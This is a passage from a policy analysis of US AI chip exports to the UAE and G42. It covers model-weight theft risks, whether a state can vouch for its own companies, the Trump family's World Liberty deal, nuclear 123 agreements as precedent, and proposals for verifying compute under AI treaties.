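At 2 kilowatts a chip, the run would draw about 26 megawatts, or 13 per cent of the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE. It would use a little over a third of the 35,000 chips that G42 was authorised to buy in 2025. With all 35,000, the customer could finish the run in 33 days.

That is enough computing power to train a leading model. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

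The Chinese company would not automatically get an equally good model. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, and a developer without them would get less from the same training run. Developers also need computing power for experiments before the final run. But several Chinese companies already build strong models, so a shortage of chips may be their more serious constraint.

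At the end of the 90 days, the customer could download the model, and all 12,900 chips would still be in their racks. The operator would almost certainly notice a job of this size, but it might not know that the customer was Chinese, or might choose not to ask.

The November rule covers this run, which uses 43 times as many chips as the threshold allows. A company that stayed at 300 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. In 90 days it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴, far too few for a run on this scale but plenty for adapting an existing model. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop frontier training, provided the operator correctly identifies the customer.

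### Stolen model weights

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train one. Nobody has publicly reported such a theft from a Gulf data centre, but this is even less informative than the lack of smuggling cases, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from an inventory and the thief has good reason to keep quiet.

There is already an opportunity to steal model weights, since Microsoft offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others from its Emirati data centres. Just Security argues that the loss of American oversight under the July 2026 rule may make theft harder to prevent. This is plausible, though the article offers no evidence that security has worsened. American developers also have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, whatever the licence conditions.

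The thief would not need many chips to run the model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, so a model that uses a trillion weights per token would need 2 × 10¹² operations for each one. At the speed assumed above, 300 chips could produce 150,000 tokens a second, or 13 billion a day. Real systems are often much slower, but even a tenth of that output would be very useful to an intelligence agency or a company.

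The limit on rentals therefore offers little protection once someone has stolen a model. China has also acquired many times that number of chips through smuggling alone, so a thief would not need the chips in the Gulf.

Security inside the building matters much more for protecting model weights than knowing where the chips are. Someone could copy a terabyte of weights out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would stretch that to more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. But a traffic limit won't stop an employee with physical access to the drives, and a busy site may need a higher limit to serve its customers.

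### The 2022 intelligence on G42 and Huawei

On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei. The technology then allegedly helped China extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. This is the most serious public allegation that G42 helped China's military, and it doesn't involve chips or model weights.

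Two of the newspaper's sources said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye. American officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

In 2024, responding to a congressional committee, G42 denied any connection to China's military. The denial came before the Financial Times report and does not settle whether technology passed from G42 to Huawei.

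The sources were anonymous and the intelligence is still secret, so outsiders can't judge how good it was. Summaries of the story also differ in how certain they are. Middle East Eye writes that the agencies "learned" of the transfer, while FDD writes that they had information "suggesting" it and calls G42's involvement unconfirmed. The story appeared while officials in Washington were arguing over whether to let G42 buy chips, so someone who opposed the sale would have had a reason to talk. That motive could have affected which details reached the newspaper, though it wouldn't make the account false.

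The Financial Times reported that it was unclear whether G42 knew the technology would reach the Chinese military, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The alleged transfer took place before G42 promised in 2023 to cut its ties with China, so it isn't evidence that G42 broke that promise.

It does show how a company could help China's military without knowing it. Flight software can have civilian uses, and a supplier may never learn what a customer does with it. A cloud provider that rents out chips has the same problem. G42's customer checks should stop Huawei itself, but they might miss an unfamiliar company working on its behalf.

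FDD called for a stronger intelligence review and urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Twenty-five days after the report appeared, the Commerce Department instead approved G42's purchase of 35,000 chips. American officials had reportedly debated the intelligence when they first received it, so the approval does not show that they had since found it wrong. They may have decided G42 had changed, or that the new licence conditions made the risk acceptable.

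## Can a state vouch for a company it controls?

Washington can ask both G42 and the Emirati government whether G42 is keeping its promises. The government's answer is useful only if it could differ from the company's. The case against relying on it has two premises:

1. A government's assurance about a company is evidence only if the government would contradict the company when the company was wrong.
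2. In Abu Dhabi, the official who would have to contradict G42 is G42's own chairman.

If both are true, the government's assurance adds little to what G42 has already promised.

### How far the premises hold

A ministry's all-clear is of little use if the ministry would rarely expose a breach. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a company is secretly serving Chinese military customers. The company would deny this whether or not it was true. If a ministry would expose such a breach half the time, its all-clear lowers the estimate to about 11 per cent. If the ministry would expose only one such breach in ten, its all-clear lowers the estimate to about 18 per cent.

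A government that vouches for a company puts its own reputation and its relations with Washington at risk. This gives it a reason to make sure the company complies, much as a deposit gives a tenant a reason to look after a flat. An Emirati assurance could therefore be useful even if it carried no information about the company.

The second premise is largely true of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs both G42 and a sovereign wealth fund. He is also one of the country's main intermediaries with Washington. He told President Trump of the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). If American officials suspected a breach, they might well have to raise it with the company's own chairman.

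G42's board does not seem very independent either. An anonymous dossier published online by Ithildin lists seven directors, though it is a weak source. Three hold senior state posts: the head of Mubadala, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and Sheikh Tahnoon. Two more are G42's chief executive and general counsel, and the other two come from its American investors, Microsoft and Silver Lake. If the list is right, every director represents the state, the management or a shareholder.

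The objection that a state has a stake in the company it vouches for applies mainly to the state's own AI companies. A customs officer in Dubai has no obvious stake in a small electronics trader, so the Emirati government's word about that trader is about as credible as any other government's. This matters because small, obscure companies are probably more likely to smuggle chips than the state's AI companies are. The objection applies at least as strongly in Saudi Arabia, where Humain's chairman is also the prime minister.

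### Does central control make compliance better?

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that central control is an advantage, because one order from the top can change a whole company. G42's break with Huawei is good evidence for this. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, which had included servers for its data centres (Fortune, 2023). Ten months later G42 was telling visitors that it had scrapped up to $2 billion worth of Chinese equipment.

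The same control produced a much less convincing result with G42's Chinese investments, which moved to another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. His authority over both companies presumably made the transfer easier. Central control therefore helps a company comply more fully when the leadership wants it to, but also makes it easier to meet the terms of a promise without fulfilling its purpose.

It does not make the government's assurance any more informative. The useful evidence came from people Sheikh Tahnoon did not employ. Outsiders know about the Huawei equipment partly because Microsoft's staff watched workers remove it, and about the investments because Bloomberg's reporters found out where they had gone.

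### Does the state have too much to lose?

The second reply is that the UAE would never risk its chip supply, its new export status and much American goodwill for a Chinese customer. The UAE has also spent heavily on its relationship with the United States, so it has good reason to protect it. Its trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge, according to The Next Web.

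How well this deters a breach depends on more than the size of the loss:

expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × chance of punishment × loss if punished

A state company could have ten times as much to lose as a private one and still have less reason to follow the rules, if it is less likely to be caught and punished. In an invented example, a private cloud company would lose $1 billion if Washington cut it off. If it breaks the rules, it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and, if caught, an 80 per cent chance of being punished, so its expected loss is $400 million. A state company would lose $10 billion, but with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and a 20 per cent chance of then being punished, its expected loss is $200 million.

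The chances of detection and punishment may well both be lower for a state company. Its government controls much of the evidence, and the ties that give the UAE so much to lose also make it harder for Washington to punish. The UAE hosts American troops, invests heavily in the United States and has supported it in a war. The State Department used the relationship as an argument against blacklisting G42 in 2023.

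In another example, the State Department approved $1.4 billion in arms for the UAE in May 2025 over the objections of senior members of Congress, who pointed to evidence that the country was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The Senate Banking Democrats describe the evidence as credible, while the UAE has denied arming the group.

Still, there is some evidence for this reply. G42 gave up Huawei after American officials made it choose, at a time when it could have been blacklisted. The fear of losing access to chips does seem to work when the threat is credible and a breach would be easy to see, but a Chinese customer who rents chips through a front company is much harder to spot than a Huawei server.

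### Would American ownership make G42 independent?

The remaining reply is that an American company can provide the independence the Emirati state lacks. This is most convincing where an American company operates the data centre. Microsoft runs its own sites in the UAE, holds the customer records and answers to BIS for them. An American shareholder provides much less independence. G42 has had American investors for years, but BIS still put an end date on G42's permission to buy chips.

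BIS has linked renewal in April 2027 to G42 becoming a "US company". Emirati officials have told Washington that G42 plans to be mostly owned by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

#### What counts as a US company

BIS has not defined the term, and each plausible definition would require something different of G42.

- If a US company is one **incorporated** in the United States, G42 could set up an American parent company and keep the same owners.
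- If it is one with its **headquarters** there, G42 would have to move its senior management, though not its data centres or most of its staff.
- If it is one that Americans mostly **own**, Sheikh Tahnoon and the other shareholders would have to sell more than half of the company.

The Federal Register notice describes the eight American companies on the approved list as "U.S.-headquartered", which is weak evidence for the second reading. Those companies also have better terms than G42, since their permission does not expire and covers all their subsidiaries. If BIS moved G42 to that part of the list, its subsidiary Khazna could also receive chips without a licence. The rule does not guarantee this, but the possibility shows how much G42 might gain from a change of nationality.

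#### The talks so far

The exploratory talks that Bloomberg reported in September 2026 covered options including an American majority shareholder and a new company set up in the United States, according to The Next Web. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was also discussing raising billions of dollars from outside investors. AGBI, a Gulf business news site, quoted one observer who thought G42's and Humain's plans were both still at an early stage.

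No sale seems to have been announced by early December, which leaves four months. That is very little time to value a company with several large subsidiaries, find a buyer and agree on who will run data centres near an active war. A new American parent company would be much quicker to arrange, so G42 may try that first if BIS will accept it.

#### What would change in law and in practice

American export rules already apply to a chip whoever owns it, so American ownership would add less to BIS's authority than it might seem to. The main legal gain would be that American courts could order an American parent company to produce records it controls, and could more easily reach its directors and assets. Just Security expects the change to give the US government greater oversight of G42's operations.

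Making G42 an American company could conflict with its encryption, which is meant partly to keep customers' data out of reach of the American Cloud Act. An American G42 would be much more exposed to that act. The Emirati government would then have to accept American access to its own data or keep that data on systems outside the new company.

Who controls the buyer would matter more than where it is based. In March 2026, Sheikh Tahnoon's group Judan was buying 50.1 per cent of Alpha Wave Global, an investment firm based in Miami, according to Semafor. There is no report that Alpha Wave wants to buy G42, but its ownership shows how the rule could fail in its purpose. If a firm with that ownership bought 51 per cent of G42, G42 would have an American majority shareholder, but Sheikh Tahnoon's group would control that shareholder. The firm's other owners would indirectly hold only about 25 per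 cent of G42 (49.9 per cent of 51 per cent).

BIS could apply the ultimate-parent test it already uses for Chinese buyers to G42, and ask who appoints the company's board.

Even a truly independent owner would face practical limits. The data centres would still depend on Emirati land, power and permits, and most of the staff would live under Emirati law. If an owner in New York and the national security adviser gave conflicting instructions to an employee in Abu Dhabi, the employee might readily obey the adviser. An investment fund would also want G42 to sell as much computing power as possible, so it would have an incentive not to turn customers away.

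American ownership might also deprive Washington of its best leverage over G42. The Next Web points out that ownership appeals to G42 because it would not need renewing. If BIS responded by making the permission permanent, G42 would no longer have to show periodically that it deserved to keep it.

### The president's family and G42's chairman

The American government, which checks the assurance, also has a conflict of interest, because the US president's family has sold part of a business to a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon.

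The business is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded in 2024. Its co-founders include the president's three sons and two sons of his special envoy to the Middle East, Steve Witkoff. Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, reported that two of Sheikh Tahnoon's associates signed the contract for the 49 per cent stake four days before the inauguration. Both held top positions at G42. A spokesperson for World Liberty confirmed the purchase.

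The buyer, Aryam Investment 1, paid half of the reported $500 million price upfront, and $187 million of that payment went to Trump family companies, according to EnterpriseAM (2026). At least $31 million reportedly went to the Witkoff family. The Senate Banking Democrats say that Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, then joined World Liberty's board, and that another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

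The president's financial disclosure for 2025 gives a larger figure. Fortune (2026) reported that his companies made nearly $263 million from the sale, and DW (2026) found more than $250 million from sales of interests in World Liberty. The disclosure does not name the buyers, and Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, concluded only that some of the money likely came from the Emirati investment. These figures don't conflict with the $187 million, which covers only the upfront payment.

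World Liberty benefited a second time when MGX, the investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin promises to exchange each digital token for a dollar, and earns interest on the dollars or similar assets it keeps in reserve. The deal raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. Bloomberg calculated that a 4 per cent return on $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

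The evidence for these claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty | World Liberty's confirmation and press reports | Documented |
| The president's companies earned about $263 million from selling stakes in 2025 | His financial disclosure | Documented, but the buyers are not named |
| MGX used USD1 for a $2 billion investment | A public announcement by World Liberty | Documented |
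| The family could earn about $30 million a year from that | Bloomberg's calculation | An estimate that depends on interest rates and on Binance keeping the coins |
| The money influenced decisions on chips | Mainly timing | Inferred, and denied by the White House and World Liberty |

#### The case that the money influenced policy

In a 2026 report, Senate Banking Democrats list ten steps that benefited the UAE after the purchase and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The steps include the 2025 chip agreement, permission for G42 to buy 35,000 chips, clearance for G42's investment in the American chipmaker Cerebras and a pardon for Binance's founder.

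The list is uneven, since ending the Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries and the last item, G42's announcement of its own plan for monitoring chips, was not a US government decision. The report says that Sheikh Tahnoon owns MGX, although CNBC calls it state-backed. The report shows how many of the administration's decisions affected his interests, but it has no document or witness connecting any of them to the payments.

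However, the stake did not bring G42 quick or special treatment in 2025. G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first authorisation under Trump, and Humain got the same number of chips on the same day. An effect on the July 2026 rule is harder to rule out, because that rule favoured the UAE alone and included a promise to consider MGX's applications favourably. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, correctly notes that the rule contains no evidence that the dealings influenced it, but nobody would expect a regulation to record such influence.

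#### The replies

World Liberty's spokesperson called any link between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false" and said a private American company should not have to meet a special standard when it raises money. The White House says the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

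These replies address the charge that the president negotiated the deal, but not the charge that he gains from it. Although a trust run by his children keeps him away from the management, his own disclosure shows that the income still reaches his companies.

Witkoff had not yet sold his stake in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025), so he held it when the two governments agreed their technology framework in May 2025. In February 2026 the White House counsel told CNN that Witkoff had divested. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them.

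Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, told Congress that the accusation assumed the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, when in fact the administration wanted to export AI chips. This is a reasonable explanation for the sale, but it explains the terms less well, because a government can want to export chips and still insist on inspections.

For verification, the motive matters less than the officials' position. A judge who owned shares in a defendant's company would have to step aside, even without proof that she would rule unfairly. The officials who control the approved list all work for the president. If BIS found that G42 had broken its promises, those officials would have to act against a company whose chief executive had joined the board of the president's family business.

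### Would Washington punish a breach?

Washington has plenty of penalties available, though each has a drawback.

| Penalty | Who would impose it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Let G42's permission lapse in April 2027 | BIS, by doing nothing | G42 keeps the chips it already has |
| Remove G42 from the approved list sooner | BIS, by issuing a new rule | It would mean a public quarrel with a wartime partner |
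| Put G42 on the Entity List | BIS, with other departments | It would cut G42 off from far more than chips |
| Fine or prosecute those responsible | BIS and the Justice Department | They would need proof, and most of it is in the UAE |
| Lower the UAE's export status | BIS | It would also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong |
| Seek damages in London | Microsoft | Microsoft would have to accuse its own partner |

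The July rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement for public comment. BIS could presumably remove G42 just as quickly.

More is publicly known about threats than about punishments. In 2023 American officials used persuasion and private warnings instead of adding G42 to the Entity List. In 2025 the Commerce Department held back G42's chips, but reportedly over investment promises. BIS does not usually announce when it delays or refuses a licence, so it may have penalised G42 for a security failure without the public knowing.

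The July rule also took away the mildest penalty for G42. When every shipment to G42 needed a licence, BIS could respond to a late report or a missing log by holding up the next order for a month. It can still do this to MGX, but most of the formal penalties left for G42 are drastic. Officials will therefore probably respond to anything less than a scandal with an informal warning.

The war makes a harsh response even less likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's support in the war as one reason for the July upgrade. Hindustan Times headlined its report *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026). Freifeld also noted the UAE's growing importance to Washington's strategy on Iran and the new revenue for American technology companies. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being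 a great partner on Iran did not necessarily show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure.

If the UAE earned its status partly by helping in a war, it may expect to keep that status as long as it keeps helping. A breach of the chip rules would then be only one of several considerations, and perhaps not the most important.

The UAE could also lose its status without breaking any promise. Just Security suggests that the July decision may be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes, and a future administration might reverse it because of the World Liberty deal alone. G42 would then lose its chips despite having followed the rules. The threat of losing access encourages G42 to comply only if access depends on compliance, and much of what now decides its access has little to do with who uses its chips.

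## Could the arrangement verify compute in countries that do not depend on American chips?

The Gulf arrangement could not verify China's AI compute. It helps the United States look for misuse of chips that American companies sold, so its checks start from the sellers' records. An inspector enforcing an international AI treaty would have to account for all of a country's computing power, including chips the country made itself and undeclared data centres.

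Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the treaty inspector's job into four questions:

- Did each declared job run as its owner described it?
- Did those jobs obey the rules?
- Did known data centres also run jobs that nobody declared?
- Does the country have large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

The Gulf's checks address parts of the first three questions, for American chips only, and do not cover undeclared data centres. This is a serious gap because a government planning to cheat will normally choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten, the government would build the hidden data centre, and the treaty's chance of detecting the cheating would in practice be one in ten.

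The Gulf terms are also one-sided. No published term gives the UAE the right to inspect an American data centre, even one that Emirati money helped build. The UAE accepts this because it wants the chips. China would be very unlikely to admit American inspectors unless Chinese inspectors could enter American sites.

### What the Gulf arrangement depends on

The arrangement needs a supplier that can withhold chips, a known number of imported chips, access to the data centres, some knowledge of who uses the chips, and a penalty that the buyer takes seriously.

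| Condition | UAE | A Gulf state that also buys Chinese chips | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier can withhold | Yes | Partly, since a rival can replace some chips | No, for chips it makes itself |
| Known number of chips | Mostly, from sellers' records | For American chips only | No |
| Access to sites | With Emirati consent | Probably only where American chips are | None under this arrangement |
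| View of use | Weak, since operators keep the records | Weak, and none for Chinese chips | None under this arrangement |
| Credible penalty | Partly, since politics may prevent it | Weaker, since the state has an alternative | Sanctions or retaliation |

The UAE clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the others. It is weakest on visibility into how the chips are used, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

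Some Gulf companies already buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. CSIS reported that the Emirati telecoms company e& launched a platform with Huawei in March 2022 that puts small servers close to mobile users, a few months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In October 2024 e& announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon. These are not large AI clusters, but a state could buy AI chips from both countries too. If it had 50,000 Nvidia chips in one building and 50,000 Huawei chips in the next, BIS could inspect the first building, but any customer turned away there could rent space in the second.

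That would be tolerable for American export control, because nobody would have misused an American chip, but it would be a failure for a treaty that limited what anyone could train.

A second supplier also weakens the first one's threats. Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* quotes a Saudi commentator close to the court on the terms for nuclear technology: "if the US pushes too hard, Saudi Arabia could partner with China instead." A Gulf government could make the same threat about chips, and it will become more believable as Huawei's products improve.

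China meets none of the conditions, and even the number of chips in the country is an estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings.

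Washington's usual penalty, refusing to sell more chips, would also have much less effect on a country that makes its own. Baker and colleagues list other responses to a treaty violation, such as sanctions, breaking the treaty in return or, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. All would also harm the country that used them, and some would be dangerous.

### The 2009 nuclear agreement

Washington already has one agreement with the UAE that covers nuclear activity throughout the country as well as American exports. American law requires a treaty-like agreement, called a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. The UAE bought its reactors from South Korea but still needed Washington's agreement, because their design contains a lot of American technology and the American company Westinghouse was a key contractor, according to The National's *How US conditions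 on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026). The United States controls chips made in Taiwan in much the same way.

The two governments signed a first version in January 2009, then renegotiated it, mainly to add an explicit ban on the most sensitive activities, and signed the new version in May. Congress had 90 days to review it, and it took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The text is publicly available as the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009).

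Enrichment increases the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Article 7 bans both throughout the UAE, whoever supplied the equipment. No other American partner had accepted such a ban in an agreement of this type. In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable fuel supply.

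Article 10 requires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee all nuclear activity in the UAE. Before Washington would license exports, the UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency's inspectors more information and access. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that supports such controls, explains that governments drew up the protocol after secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea had shown that ordinary inspections were not enough. The protocol lets the IAEA visit more kinds of site, arrive at short notice, take environmental samples over a wide area and follow up suspicions at undeclared sites.

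If the IAEA stopped applying its safeguards, the United States and the UAE would have to arrange an equivalent system immediately, one that let American officials review the design of facilities, demand records and install their own measuring devices. The UAE could object to a particular inspector only on reasonable grounds.

After a serious breach, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. It must pay fair market value for anything it takes back. If the breach was accidental and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give it time to do so. The main duties continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the material or equipment stays in the country and remains usable.

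The United States confirmed that its terms for the UAE would be no worse than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Nour Eid, a researcher quoted by DW, describes this as a right to renegotiate, but the remedy in the text is slightly weaker. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details and for talks about a possible amendment. The United States and the UAE must both agree to any change.

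The chip arrangement is much looser:

| | Nuclear agreement | Chip arrangement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public, with a review by Congress | The 2025 framework is unpublished; the July 2026 rule is public |
| Activities given up | Enrichment and reprocessing | None publicly |
| Main checker | An international body | The operators, with some checks by BIS and Nvidia |
| Coverage | All nuclear activity in the UAE | American chips |
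| Return of goods after a breach | Yes, with payment | No published right |
| Duration | 30 years, with some duties lasting longer | G42's permission to buy ends in April 2027 |

In the nuclear agreement, the United States also promised not to seek commercial advantage by withholding its consent to sensitive nuclear work. A similar promise for chips would prevent Washington from delaying licences over investment, as the Commerce Department reportedly did in 2025. It would also make it clearer that access to chips depended on security.

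It also largely avoids the problem of a state vouching for its own company. The UAE keeps its own nuclear accounts, but they are checked by IAEA inspectors, none of whom works for the company that runs the reactors.

### The Saudi nuclear agreement

Saudi Arabia has negotiated easier nuclear terms. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) reported that the U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026 and that the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. On 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

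The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the new Congress could make the agreement harder to carry out. President Trump has also said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, though the agreement's text contains no such condition.

The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, but a separate safeguards agreement gives the IAEA extra powers at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors would have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already at the site. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, found that the IAEA would carry out the inspections, although DW described the arrangement as leaving the agency out. The IAEA's standard safeguards, which have applied in Saudi Arabia since 2009, would still cover the rest of its nuclear programme.

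The extra checks would help show whether anyone had diverted American material but would do much less to reveal a secret Saudi facility, so the Arms Control Association considers them a poor substitute for the protocol. FDD (2026) also warns that without the protocol, Saudi Arabia might build undeclared sites that the IAEA could not detect. The Gulf chip arrangement has the same limit because it too covers only what the supplier provided.

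Saudi Arabia has not given up enrichment either. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense in the kingdom. If they then agree, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a further study. If the first study went against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it without the United States after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites. Two side letters remain confidential, so the public doesn't know all the terms.

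Once the agreement takes effect, the UAE will have a good case for asking for talks under its equal-terms clause, so easier terms for one country could loosen the terms for another. Chip policy has no published clause of this kind.

In an assessment sent to Congress, the American government also warns that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on exports and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Saudi officials may therefore have limited legal power to stop a trader from sending American servers abroad.

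### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The UAE could give up uranium enrichment and still have nuclear power, because it could buy fuel from abroad. Computing has no equivalent step to give up. The same chips can answer a bank's questions and train a military model on the same day, so an inspector has to check what the chips are doing as well as what kind of building they are in.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that inspectors can sample. Training a model uses a lot of electricity, but so does a factory, and the finished model leaves no trace in the soil. The difference is one of degree, since states have also hidden centrifuges in small or underground sites.

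The two agreements also guard against different countries. In 2009 the danger was that the UAE might build a bomb itself. With chips, Washington worries mostly about China, so an inspector needs to know who the data centre's customers are, which is less of a concern at a nuclear plant. Taking back chips is also less useful than taking back nuclear fuel, because removing the fuel removes the material for a bomb, while a customer who loses the chips still has the model it trained on them.

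The IAEA had decades of experience by 2009, and the UAE was already a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate. Nuclear suppliers, including China and Russia, also share guidelines that call for the Additional Protocol, or an equivalent, before they sell enrichment technology. The guidelines aren't binding, but they make it harder for a buyer to play one supplier off against another. American and Chinese chip companies have no shared guidelines like these.

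### What researchers propose for AI treaties

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks for a treaty on large-scale AI. The first uses security features built into the chips. Two more use equipment attached from outside, such as sensors that measure power use and taps that record the data passing between chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could help answer all four of the inspector's questions, so the system would still work if one layer failed.

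Inspectors could, for example, check a data centre's declared jobs from outside by metering its power. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 10,000 chips running for 90 days use about 43 gigawatt-hours. If the declared jobs should have needed only 30, the operator would have to explain the other 13. The cause may be innocent, such as an inefficient program, so inspectors need good estimates of how much energy each kind of job should use. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

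They conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system. But engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices, and a determined state could probably get round the current technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a more recent proposal for verifying known data centres. The inspector records time-stamped fingerprints of all the data going in and out of a cluster, and the operator may later have to show that its declared jobs match them. This could suit countries that distrust each other's chips, but it does not cover undeclared computers.

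Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, including Baker's and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues. According to their comparison, Harack's report includes inspectors inside data centres and chip factories, special inspections when cheating is suspected, a register of where chips are, satellites, and protection for whistleblowers.

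Seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations, which G42's planned system partly resembles. Only two include the know-your-customer checks that the Gulf arrangement relies on, probably because their purpose is different. An export-control officer cares most about who is using a chip, while an inspector enforcing a limit on training cares more about the size and nature of the job.

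#### Finding what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the hardest part of the problem. They judge that satellites can reliably find sites of more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s, mainly because such sites have large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

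Those limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding it, the paper cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites than the public research the paper relies on suggests.

How much this matters depends on what a treaty prohibits. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table uses an assumed training speed of 40 per cent of that.

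| Hidden cluster | Would satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Almost certainly not | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Probably not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably, unless someone hid it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very probably, though it might still be hidden | 7 hours | 290 days |

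The chips in a single container could exceed the strictest limit within a year. The loosest limit would be far easier to enforce, because exceeding it in the same time would take about 80,000 H100s. But that limit is 10²⁷ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶, so it would do little to restrict today's leading models.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a large cluster under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. According to the paper, it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale needed for frontier training.

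Inspectors would have less searching to do if they could track every new chip from the factory. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories could not produce frontier AI chips today.

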